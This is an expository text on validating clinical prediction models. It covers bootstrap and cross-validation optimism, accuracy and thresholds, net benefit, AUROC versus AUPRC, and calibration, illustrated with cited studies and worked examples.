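In step 4 of the bootstrap correction, the team tests each bootstrap model on the original dataset. About 63% of those patients were also in the sample used to fit the model. The overlap does little harm for a regression with few coefficients, which can't memorise these patients' outcomes, but a flexible model may memorise them.

The nearest-neighbour rule shows how large the effect can be. On coin-flip outcomes, its apparent accuracy is 100% and its true accuracy 50%. Each bootstrap model also gets 100% on its own sample. On the original dataset it gets the 63.2% of patients it has seen right, and half of the remaining 36.8%:

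accuracy on the original dataset = 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.5 = 81.6%

The estimated optimism is 18.4 percentage points, and the corrected accuracy is 81.6% for a rule that is useless.

In *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (2023), Coley, Liao and colleagues found the same problem in a real model with a very large dataset. They used random forests with more than 100 predictors to estimate the risk of suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit. The development data covered 9.6 million visits from 2009 to 2014, of which 2,318 preceded a suicide. They built one forest on a random half of the people and another on everyone, and tested both on 3.75 million visits from 2015 to 2017.

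| Model built on | Internal validation | Estimated AUROC | AUROC on later visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the people | Test on the other half | 0.846 | 0.814 |
| Everyone | Five-fold cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| Everyone | Bootstrap correction | 0.878 | 0.811 |

Changes in the patients over time may explain some of the drop on later visits, but they can't explain why the bootstrap estimate was 0.046 higher than the cross-validation estimate for the same forest and the same data. At a threshold that flagged the riskiest 10% of visits, estimated sensitivity was 63.2% with the bootstrap and 50.5% with cross-validation. Sensitivity on the later visits was 53.0%. A health system relying on the bootstrap would have expected to catch about a fifth more of these cases than it did.

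Researchers still use the bootstrap correction for such models. *Interpretable machine learning–based prediction of 90-day mortality after endovascular treatment*, a stroke study, reports an AUROC of 0.877 for a random forest under cross-validation and 0.976 after bootstrap correction. Extra trees, a related method, scored higher than the forest under cross-validation (0.898) but lower after bootstrap correction (0.960), so the choice of validation method changed which model looked better. *Routine Laboratory-Based Machine Learning for Discriminating Multiple Myeloma from Clinical Mimickers* reports 0.950 and 0.989 respectively for its forest, and explicitly warns against relying on the higher figure.

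Other versions of the bootstrap partly fix the problem. One tests each bootstrap model only on the patients its sample missed. Because these models learn from fewer distinct patients, their scores tend to be too low, and Efron's .632 estimator compensates by mixing in the apparent score:

.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent score + 0.632 × score on missed patients

For the coin flips this gives 68.4%, which is better than 81.6% but still wrong. The later .632+ estimator increases the weight on the missed patients when overfitting is severe:

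weight = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368*R*), where *R* = (apparent score − score on missed patients) / (apparent score − score for guessing)

With coin flips, *R* is 1, all the weight goes to the missed patients, and the estimate is a correct 50%. The formula works less well for a forest that has learned something real. If its apparent AUROC is 1.00 and its AUROC on missed patients is 0.83, *R* is 0.34, the weight on missed patients is 0.72, and the estimate is 0.88. A perfect apparent score is uninformative about such a model, so giving it any weight pushes the estimate up. Coley and colleagues also expect both estimators to overestimate performance in settings like theirs.

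Cross-validation is safer than the bootstrap for random forests and other methods that can nearly memorise their training data, because it never tests a model on a patient whose data it was trained on.

### When nesting is worth its cost

Comparing 30 settings with five-fold cross-validation takes 150 model fits. Nested cross-validation with five outer and five inner folds takes 755, and repeating it 20 times takes 15,100. That many fits take a few minutes for a logistic regression on 200 patients but may be impossible for a large neural network.

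The benefit depends on how much luck could have raised the best score. The earlier formula for the best of several equal models gives a rough estimate. With 200 patients and a true accuracy of 80%, choosing among ten settings whose scores correlate at 0.9 inflates the winning score by about 1.4 percentage points. Choosing among ten types of model whose scores correlate at 0.5 inflates it by about 3 points.

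In a very large dataset, this inflation almost disappears. Coley and colleagues used the same five folds to choose among 12 combinations of settings and to estimate the performance of the one they chose. Their estimate of 0.832 was still within the 95% interval for performance at later visits (0.768 to 0.849). With more than 2,000 events and only 12 combinations to compare, nested cross-validation would probably have changed the estimate little.

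A team that uses the outcomes to choose predictors should always repeat that choice inside the folds, because in Vabalas and colleagues' simulations, choosing predictors on the full dataset caused more bias than tuning on it. Ordinary repeated cross-validation is enough if the team fixed the predictors and settings in advance, since there is nothing to nest. Most small clinical studies fall between these cases. They tune a few settings on a few hundred patients, so the inflation is large enough to matter and nesting takes little extra computing.

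### Patients the table doesn't contain

Every resampling method reuses the same 200 people, so none can correct for a group that happens to be unusually easy to classify, and neither can averaging over many random splits.

Resampling also can't reproduce a change in the patients or in how a hospital treats and records them. Between Coley and colleagues' two periods, the share of visits with a recent depression questionnaire rose from 13.5% to 43.3%, and the share made by patients with Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, rose from 4.2% to 11.0%. The rate of suicide after a visit fell from 24 to 19 per 100,000. Among the riskiest 10% of visits, the cross-validation estimate of the proportion followed by suicide was about a third too high, although its estimate of the AUROC was close.

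The surgical team faces the same limit with any group its hospital didn't treat. If none of the 200 patients was over 80, no fold or bootstrap sample will contain anyone over 80, and the team will have no evidence of how the model performs in that age group.

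## What accuracy hides: event rates, thresholds and the cost of errors

Even if the surgical team knew its model's accuracy on future patients, free of optimism, leakage and chance, a doctor could still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Accuracy depends on how common the event is, and it gives a missed complication and a false alarm the same weight.

### One model at three event rates

Take 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the event, and a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%.

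| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 895 patients correctly, an accuracy of 89.5%. A rule that predicts "no event" for everybody classifies 950 correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but finds none of the 50 events.

Accuracy usually changes with the mix of patients, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same, because it pools patients with and without the event. In the next table, the model is fixed and only the event rate changes.

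| Event rate | Accuracy of the model | Accuracy of always predicting "no event" | Flagged patients who have the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89.5% | 95% | 30% |
| 30% | 87% | 70% | 77% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 89% |

The model's accuracy falls as the event becomes more common, even though its advantage over the "no event" rule grows. The last column is the positive predictive value, which computer scientists call precision. A model beats the "no event" rule on accuracy only if more than half of the patients it flags have the event. For this model, that requires an event rate above one in nine.

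In the surgical study, always predicting "no complication" would be correct for 70% of the 200 patients, so the reported 90% accuracy means 40 more correct predictions. If only 10% of the patients had had a complication, 90% accuracy would have been no better than always predicting "no complication".

Balanced accuracy is 85% in every row of the table, but it can still make a model look better than it is when events are very rare. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on the early detection of cancerous changes in the oesophagus, warns that even a low false-alarm rate can produce an unmanageable number of false alarms in such cases. If 5 of 1,000 patients had the event, the example model would flag 4 of them and about 100 patients without it.

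### The threshold behind a yes-or-no prediction

The surgical team counted any predicted risk above 50% as a prediction of "complication". This is a common default, and it gives the highest possible accuracy when the predicted risks are correct. If a patient's risk is *r*, predicting a complication is right with probability *r* and predicting no complication is right with probability 1 − *r*, so predicting a complication is more likely to be right only when *r* exceeds 0.5.

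When events are uncommon, few patients have a risk above the default threshold. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* tested models that predict from tissue images whether a tumour has the HER2 marker. About 21% of the samples were positive. The AUROCs were 0.71 to 0.74, but at the default threshold the models found only 7% to 8% of the positive samples.

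A doctor needs a threshold that reflects the consequences of acting. Let *B* be the benefit of treating a patient who would otherwise have the event, and *H* the harm of treating one who would not. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

*r* × *B* > (1 − *r*) × *H*

The threshold *t* is the risk at which the two sides are equal, which gives

*t*/(1 − *t*) = *H*/*B*

*The continuous net benefit* (2024) sets out the same relation for statins, drugs that lower the risk of heart attack and stroke. The relation also lets us infer from a doctor's threshold how that doctor weighs the two errors. If a doctor acts at a risk of 10%, *H*/*B* is 1/9, so the doctor accepts up to nine false alarms for each case found. The limit is 19 false alarms per case at a threshold of 5%, and 1.5 at 40%.

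*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), a guide to performance measures, gives an example from ovarian surgery. The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. Discussions with clinicians from several countries put reasonable thresholds for this choice between 5% and 40%, all below 50%.

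Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the threshold that maximises a statistic such as the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). In the example with 50 events, finding one more event raises sensitivity by 1/50, and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/950. Maximising the Youden index, or balanced accuracy, therefore means accepting up to 19 false alarms for each extra event found. This corresponds to a threshold of 5%, which is the event rate, but the event rate does not determine how harmful unnecessary treatment would be.

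### Proper measures

A performance measure is proper if, on average, no model can score better than one that gives every patient the correct risk. It is strictly proper if every other set of predicted risks scores worse.

The Brier score is strictly proper. It is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. For a patient with true risk *r* and predicted risk *p*, its expected value is

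*r*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *r*)*p*² = (*p* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*)

The second term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *r*.

Accuracy fails this test at most clinical thresholds. Suppose 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%, and doctors act when the predicted risk is at least 10%. A model that correctly predicts 20% for everyone flags all 100 patients and classifies about 20 correctly, so it has lower accuracy than a model that wrongly predicts 5%, flags nobody and classifies about 80 correctly. At a threshold of 50%, accuracy passes the weaker version of the test, because a wrong model can match the correct one but not beat it.

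F1 is a popular alternative to accuracy for rare events. It combines precision with recall, the computer scientists' name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. In the table of 1,000 patients, F1 is 80/185 = 0.43. The formula leaves out the 855 patients whom the model correctly left alone. If the researchers instead defined the absence of the event as the outcome to predict, the same predictions would give an F1 of 0.94.

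Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people with an event rate of about 30%, and scored correct and deliberately distorted risks at a threshold of 10%. Three of their 11 models show the problem:

| Predicted risks | Accuracy | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40.8% | 0.500 | 0.177 |
| Too low for everybody | 61.1% | 0.559 | 0.203 |
| Below 50%: divided by ten; above 50%: pushed towards 100% | 73.7% | 0.437 | 0.232 |

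The correct risks had the best Brier score but scored lower than both distorted versions on accuracy and than one of them on F1. Tuning a model for accuracy at this threshold would favour predictions that are too low.

### What the AUROC measures and leaves out

The AUROC doesn't need a threshold. If each patient who had the event is paired with each patient who didn't, it is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who had the event. With 50 events among 1,000 patients, there are 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs. Adding patients without the event creates more pairs, but the expected share stays the same if the new patients resemble the existing patients without the event.

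The AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of event-free patients flagged, at every possible threshold. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, simulated three models of different quality on 10,000 cases, with events making up 1%, 10% or 50% of cases. Each model's median AUROC was the same at all three rates.

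The AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it is unaffected by errors in the size of the predicted risks that preserve the ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX prediction by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged. The model would then give a woman with an 80% probability of cancer a probability of 0.8%, and no surgeon following it would recommend the more extensive operation. Detecting such errors requires assessing calibration.

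The AUROC also averages over the whole ranking, including parts that no doctor would use. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) constructed two models with an AUROC of 0.8, although one was clearly better at placing events at the very top of the ranking. A hospital that can offer extra care only to the few patients at highest risk would want that model. The AUROC also doesn't measure the harm of a false positive or a false negative. For both reasons, no particular AUROC makes a model useful.

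### Net benefit

Net benefit puts the doctor's trade-off into the score. For *n* patients and a threshold *t*,

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm cancels one-ninth of a case found. For the 1,000 patients, the three possible policies give

model: 40/1,000 − (95/1,000) × 1/9 = 0.029

treat everyone: 50/1,000 − (950/1,000) × 1/9 = −0.056

treat no one: 0

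The model is less accurate than treating no one, which is 95% accurate, but it is considerably more useful. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a gain of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to finding one more case per 100 people with no extra false alarms. The model's net benefit of 0.029 is therefore equivalent to finding 29 of the 50 cases in 1,000 people with no false alarms.

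*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives a simpler way to compare these policies. A model is better than treating no one if the event rate among the patients it flags is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the event rate among those it doesn't flag is below the threshold. Here the two rates are 29.6% and 1.2%, so these yes-or-no predictions are worth following for a doctor whose threshold is between those values.

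The formula also shows what a comparison of accuracies assumes. At a threshold of 50%, net benefit is (TP − FP)/*n*, and

accuracy = net benefit at 50% + share of patients without the event

In the example, this is −0.055 + 0.95 = 0.895. Ranking models by accuracy on the same patients therefore gives the same order as ranking them by net benefit for a doctor who considers a false alarm as bad as a missed case. In the simulation by Van Calster and colleagues, where the threshold was 10%, the distorted model with 73.7% accuracy had a net benefit of 0.096, compared with 0.231 for the correct risks.

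Suppose the surgeons can monitor patients more closely after the operation, and would accept monitoring 19 patients unnecessarily to catch one complication. If they follow the published yes-or-no predictions, with 48 true and 8 false alarms among 200 patients, the net benefit is 48/200 − (8/200) × 1/19 = 0.238. Monitoring all 200 gives 60/200 − (140/200) × 1/19 = 0.263, so the surgeons would do better to monitor everyone than to follow the predictions, even though the predictions are 90% accurate. The model might still help if they flagged patients at a predicted risk of 5% instead of 50%, but the published accuracy doesn't measure how well it performs at that threshold.

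Doctors and patients weigh the errors differently, so researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows the model's net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

Some researchers prefer expected cost, the average cost of errors per patient, with a chosen cost for each type of error. If a missed case costs 9 and a false alarm costs 1, the expected cost is (10 × 9 + 95)/1,000 = 0.185 for the model, 0.45 for treating no one and 0.95 for treating everyone, the same order as before. Net benefit uses the threshold implied by the costs, while expected cost uses whichever threshold gives the lowest cost in the data. A model whose predicted risks are all ten times too low can therefore have a low expected cost, even though a doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk of at least 10% would miss many cases.

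### The 2025 guidance and its ovarian cancer example

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, a guide by Van Calster and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), assesses 32 performance measures: 3 of discrimination, 6 of calibration, 9 of overall performance (such as the Brier score), 11 of classification at a threshold and 3 of clinical utility.

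The guide assesses whether each measure is proper, and whether it either describes only statistical performance or correctly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both conditions, 14 meet one, and only F1 meets neither. All 11 classification measures, including accuracy and balanced accuracy, are improper at most clinically relevant thresholds.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. Researchers may add descriptive measures, either sensitivity together with specificity or the positive together with the negative predictive value.

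Researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women with an ovarian tumour, which was malignant in 434 of them. At a risk threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 women with a malignant tumour and 164 with a benign one, and missed 20 with a malignant tumour. The predicted risks were too low on average, so the researchers recalibrated them, which changed the size of the risks but not the ranking of the women.

| | Original model | After recalibration |
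|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Sensitivity at 10% | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity at 10% | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy at 10% | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 at 10% | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Net benefit at 10% | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Recalibration improved the predicted risks, but accuracy fell by ten percentage points. At the same threshold, the recalibrated model detected about 13 more malignant tumours and produced about 105 more false alarms. A surgeon who accepts nine false alarms per cancer detected would accept up to 117 for those 13, so the change was narrowly worthwhile.

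The gain in net benefit is tiny, and the researchers measured it on the same women they had used for the recalibration. It is therefore weak evidence that recalibration helped these patients, but better evidence that accuracy can fall sharply without any loss of usefulness. Operating extensively on all 894 women would have had an accuracy of 48.5% and a net benefit of 0.428, not far below the model's. When nearly half of the tumours are malignant and missing one is so harmful, even a model with an AUROC of 0.91 can improve only modestly on treating everyone.

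### The dispute over precision and recall for rare events

Many researchers consider the AUROC misleading when events are rare and prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every threshold. The area under this curve (AUPRC) equals the event rate for a model that guesses, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is poor if half the patients have the event and impressive if 2% do.

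Saito and Rehmsmeier use simulated data to argue for the precision-recall curve. At one point on the ROC curve, a model finds 500 of 1,000 events and flags 16% of the cases without the event. With 1,000 cases without the event, that means 160 false alarms, and about three-quarters of the flagged cases have the event. With 10,000, it means 1,600 false alarms, and only about a quarter of the flagged cases have the event. The ROC curve is identical in both, but the precision-recall curve is much lower in the second.

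Clinical researchers make similar arguments. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia* uses the AUPRC because adverse outcomes were few and a model could have a high AUROC but poor sensitivity. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, which covers more than 17,000 hospital patients with covid-19, a model for predicting dialysis had an AUROC of 0.928 but identified only 37% of the patients who needed it. This is a serious failure for a hospital planning its dialysis services. But the 37% applies to one threshold, and a lower threshold would find more of these patients but raise more false alarms. The remedy is to choose the threshold deliberately, since calculating an AUROC or AUPRC does not involve choosing one.

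Richardson and colleagues reply that rare events don't inflate the AUROC, because it estimates how well a model separates the two groups whatever their sizes. In their simulations, the AUPRC of the same model changed drastically with the event rate, and subtracting or dividing by the score from random guessing did not correct this. This makes AUPRCs hard to compare between hospitals. They trace the belief that rare events inflate the AUROC to a remark in a well-known paper by Davis and Goadrich, who explained the intuition behind it but did not demonstrate it.

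McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* that the two measures weight ranking errors differently. Suppose a model ranks a patient without the event just above one with it. With 50 events among 1,000 patients, swapping the two raises the AUROC by 1/47,500, wherever they are in the ranking. The usual estimate of the AUPRC averages the precision at each event's place in the ranking. Moving the first event from second place to first raises the AUPRC by 0.01, while moving the last event from 500th place to 499th raises it by 0.000004, about 2,500 times less.

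That emphasis suits a laboratory choosing a few promising molecules for expensive tests, but not cancer screening, where the most serious errors are cases ranked too low to be flagged. McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups of patients in which the event is more common. In a simulation of two groups with event rates of 5% and 1%, one procedure for selecting models by AUPRC made the ranking worse in the 1% group. Results were mixed on four real datasets, where the groups' event rates were closer. The researchers found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for rare events, 167 of which cited nothing in support.

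The critics do not agree on a replacement. For users who care only about the highest-risk patients, Richardson and colleagues suggest the area under the first part of the ROC curve. Van Calster and colleagues advise against both this partial area and the AUPRC, because they mix ranking performance with an unstated judgement about how serious each type of error is.

Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that doctors need to know how many alarms will be false. The AUROC doesn't measure this, and neither does the AUPRC, which averages precision over thresholds that nobody will use. For the example model, a doctor learns more from knowing that 5% of patients have the event and that the model flags 135 of every 1,000 patients, 40 of them correctly.

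## Calibration: whether predicted risks match what happens

A surgeon who monitors every patient with a predicted risk of at least 5% needs a prediction of 5% to roughly match the actual risk. Neither accuracy nor the AUROC measures this.

### Four levels of calibration

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What has to be true | How researchers check it |
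|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the event rate | Observed-to-expected ratio or calibration intercept |
| Weak | The average is right, and predicted risks are on average neither too extreme nor too close to the event rate | Calibration intercept and slope |
| Moderate | Of the patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10% have the event, and so on for every other predicted risk | Smoothed calibration plot |
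| Strong | The predicted risk is right for every combination of predictor values | No practical method |

Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 men and 100 women, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women have the event. The overall rate is 20%, so the model is moderately calibrated. It is not strongly calibrated, because the rate is 10% for men and 30% for women. Nobody can check strong calibration fully, since even 20 yes-or-no predictors have more than a million combinations.

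### How to read the measures

The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of events divided by the sum of the predicted risks. If the surgical model's predicted risks for 200 new patients add up to 75, and 60 of those patients have a complication, the ratio is 60/75 = 0.80. The predicted risks are too high on average if the ratio is below 1 and too low if it is above 1.

The intercept and slope come from two logistic regressions on the new patients. Each has a single predictor, *L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds of the predicted risk *p*:

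calibration intercept *a*: log-odds of the event = *a* + *L*

calibration slope *b*: log-odds of the event = *a*′ + *b* × *L*

The ideal intercept is 0, and a negative one means the risks are too high on average. The ideal slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too close to the average. Some papers, such as *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, report *a*′ as the intercept, and *a*′ can differ from *a* when the slope is not 1. In the ovarian cancer example, ADNEX's risks were too low on average, with an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.23 and an intercept of 0.81. Its slope was 0.93, so the spread of the risks was about right.

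A slope of 1 does not by itself show that predicted risks are accurate, because the slope is still exactly 1 when a model's predicted odds are three times too high for everybody. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, looked at 40 papers that used the slope and found that 30 interpreted it as a measure of calibration. Stevens and Poppe argue that the slope does not necessarily measure calibration.

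A smoothed calibration plot has the predicted risk on the horizontal axis and a smoothed estimate of the observed event rate on the vertical axis. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal. Where the curve is below the diagonal, the predicted risks are too high. When the calibration slope is below 1, the curve is typically too flat, above the diagonal at low risks and below it at high ones. The plot can also show errors that the intercept and slope don't reveal, such as risks that are wrong only in the middle of the range. The integrated calibration index is the average vertical distance between the curve and the diagonal across all patients.

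Many papers use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test instead, which compares observed and expected events in groups of patients. Van Calster and colleagues advise against it because it has low power, depends on arbitrary groups, and gives a P value that doesn't show the size or direction of the error.

### Why small samples produce a slope below 1

An ordinary logistic regression always has a calibration slope of exactly 1 and an intercept of 0 on the patients it was trained on. If multiplying all the coefficients by 0.6 improved the fit to those patients, the fitting procedure would already have done it. The slope on the training patients therefore doesn't show how well calibrated the model will be on new patients.

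On new patients, errors in the coefficients matter. A patient's predicted log-odds are the correct value plus an error, and these errors spread the predictions out without spreading out the actual risks. If the correct log-odds have variance *V* across patients, and the errors are unrelated to them and have variance *E*, then

slope ≈ *V* / (*V* + *E*)

With standard deviations of 1 for the correct values and 0.8 for the errors, the slope is about 1/1.64 = 0.61. A larger sample reduces the errors and brings the slope closer to 1. The shrinkage factor in sample size formulas is a forecast of this slope.

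*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) measured the effect in simulations with eight predictors, where every patient's true risk was known. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, a lightly penalised logistic regression had a median calibration slope of 0.72 to 0.75. At an event rate of 3%, or about six events, the median slope was 0.53 in the simplest scenario.

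Even 3,000 patients were often too few to produce a well-calibrated model. Ebrahim called a model weakly calibrated if its intercept and slope were within 0.1 of their ideal values and its average predicted risk was almost exactly right. This standard is strict, since a slope of 0.89 fails it. About three-quarters of the regressions built on 3,000 patients met it when the event rate was 10%, but no more than half did when the rate was 3%.

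Tabular foundation models were less overconfident in the smallest samples. With 200 patients and an event rate of 10%, one of them, TabPFN-3.5, had median calibration slopes between 1.02 and 1.19. By 3,000 patients, it was about as well calibrated as the regression. Another, TabICLv2, was less well calibrated at that size, apparently largely because a default setting makes its predictions more extreme.

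### What a slope of 0.6 does to predicted risks

Suppose the surgical team tests its model on new patients and finds *b* = 0.6 and *a*′ = 0. A predicted risk of 90% has log-odds of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.32, which corresponds to a risk of 1/(1 + e^(−1.32)) = 79%. The same calculation gives the other columns:

| Predicted risk | 1% | 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
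| Actual risk | 6% | 15% | 21% | 50% | 79% | 94% |

The fault doesn't show in the accuracy at a 50% threshold, because correcting the risks would leave every patient on the same side of 50%. It doesn't show in the AUROC either, because the correction would leave the patients in the same order.

A doctor who treats patients with a risk above 10% would make many wrong decisions with this model. The doctor would leave every patient with a predicted risk between 2.5% and 10% untreated, although their actual risk is between 10% and 21%.

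### Two heart models with nearly the same AUROC

Van Calster and colleagues describe a published comparison of QRISK2-2011, a predecessor of QR4, with NICE Framingham, a version of the American Framingham model. Both models predict cardiovascular disease within ten years, and researchers tested them on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom.

| | QRISK2-2011 | NICE Framingham |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.771 | 0.776 |
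| Calibration | Good | Risks too high |
| Men aged 35 to 74 with a predicted risk of at least 20%, per 1,000 | 110 | 206 |

The traditional threshold for treatment was a predicted risk of 20%. A health service that chose NICE Framingham, the model with the higher AUROC, would have selected almost twice as many men for treatment, because a predicted risk of 20% from that model corresponded to a lower actual risk.

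### Balancing the classes inflates the risks

Many researchers balance the training data so that events make up half of it. They may add artificial patients with SMOTE, copy real patients who had the event, or discard patients who didn't. Others leave the data unchanged and give each event more weight when fitting the model. In logistic regression, giving a patient a weight of nine has the same effect on the coefficients as including that patient nine times.

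All these methods change the event rate from which the model learns. If 10% of patients have the event, balancing multiplies the odds of the event by nine, and a patient with an actual risk of 10% gets a predicted risk of about 50%. For an event rate π, the odds go up by a factor of (1 − π)/π, so one would expect

calibration intercept ≈ −ln( (1 − π)/π )

This gives −0.85 at an event rate of 30%, −2.20 at 10% and −4.60 at 1%. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations that agree closely with these values. Each logistic regression was fitted to 2,500 or 5,000 simulated patients, with or without balancing, and tested on 100,000 others. After balancing, the median intercepts were no higher than −0.7, −2.1 and −4.5 at the three event rates, respectively. Without balancing, they were between −0.05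 and 0.03. The simulations gave no evidence that balancing systematically improved the AUROC.

The formula also works on real clinical data. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with three methods of balancing. These are their results for logistic regression on three of the smaller datasets, next to the value from the formula:

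| Outcome | Records | Event rate | Intercept from formula | Intercept without balancing | Intercept after balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.61 to −0.67 |
| Raised ketones in type 1 diabetes | 1,768 | 21.6% | −1.29 | −0.09 | −1.27 to −1.38 |
| Coronary artery disease | 4,407 | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.05 to −2.12 |

Across all ten datasets, the typical change in AUROC was between −0.01 and −0.002, so the models lost calibration and gained nothing in ranking.

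Researchers usually balance the data because the unbalanced model finds too few events. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues show that changing the threshold solves this problem, using data on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian tumours, 20% of them malignant. At a threshold of 50%, the unbalanced model had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%. Sensitivity rose to between 69% and 75%, and specificity fell to between 74% and 78%, when they either lowered the threshold to 19%, the event rate in the training data, or balanced the data and kept the threshold at 50%. But balancing inflated the predicted risks so much that, for doctors who act at a risk of 30% or more, using the balanced models was worse than treating nobody.

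In the simulations, re-estimating the intercept on the original data removed nearly all of the inflation. This may not be enough for flexible methods. When Andersen and colleagues used SMOTE with a tabular foundation model on the ketone data, the intercept was 0.02, close to the ideal of 0, but the slope was 0.48, far below the ideal of 1. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations of machine-learning methods in which recalibration could not always correct the miscalibration. Since balancing also rarely improves how well a model ranks patients by risk, there is little reason to use it.

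### How rarely studies report calibration

Ghimire and colleagues found calibration results in only 385 of the 1,063 neurosurgical studies they reviewed (36%). Even among the 451 studies that reported an AUROC, only 45% had calibration results.

An older review, *External validation of multivariable prediction models* (2014), found much the same. It covered 78 articles, published in 2010, that tested models on separate data. Of these, 53 (68%) did not report calibration, and only 11 included a calibration plot. The two reviews cover different kinds of study, so they can't show a trend, but calibration is still missing from most papers in at least one large field.

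Studies of class balancing report calibration even less often. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies, most of which proposed new balancing methods, and none reported a calibration measure. Those studies therefore could not have detected poor calibration, which is the main harm that balancing does.

### Estimating calibration by resampling and on new patients

A team with no new patients can correct the slope for optimism with the same bootstrap procedure used for the AUROC. An ordinary logistic regression has a slope of 1 on the bootstrap sample it was fitted to, so the corrected slope is the average slope of the bootstrap models on the original dataset. If that average is 0.6, the surgical team should report 0.6 and shrink the model's coefficients. Cross-validation is safer for very flexible methods, and the team can then estimate the slope by fitting one regression to the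 pooled predictions from all the folds.

Resampling is a weak test of mean calibration, because the average prediction matches the event rate of the development data almost automatically. An exception occurs when a team has balanced the numbers of patients with and without the event in its training data. If the team repeats the balancing in each resampling round and tests on data it hasn't balanced, the inflated risks will show up in the calibration intercept.

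The team applies the finished model unchanged to new patients and calculates all the measures, including the intercept. For a smoothed curve, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. That means about 670 new patients at the surgical study's event rate of 30%, and 4,000 at a rate of 5%. The validation datasets in the 2014 review had a median of only 106 events. A team with fewer than 200 events can reasonably report only the intercept and slope.

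Calibration estimates are also imprecise in a very small test set. If the surgical model's predicted log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the true calibration slope is 0.6, a slope estimated from 40 test patients has a margin of error of more than 0.5 either way, so the team could not tell a badly overfitted model from a well-calibrated one. With 670 patients, the margin is about 0.13.

### What recalibration can repair

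Recalibration adjusts an existing model in one of two small ways, both of which need little data. Re-estimating only the intercept corrects risks that are too high or too low on average. Logistic recalibration also multiplies all the coefficients by a single number, which corrects predictions that are too extreme. For the model with a slope of 0.6, logistic recalibration would replace each predicted risk in the earlier table with the actual risk below it.

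Neither version can improve the AUROC, because neither can correct a coefficient that is wrong relative to the others or add a missing predictor. Those changes require refitting the model, which takes much more data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease that researchers tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its calibration intercept was −1.04, so its predicted odds were nearly three times too high on average, and its calibration slope was 0.63. The sample was large enough for the researchers to re-estimate all the coefficients, and calibration improved.

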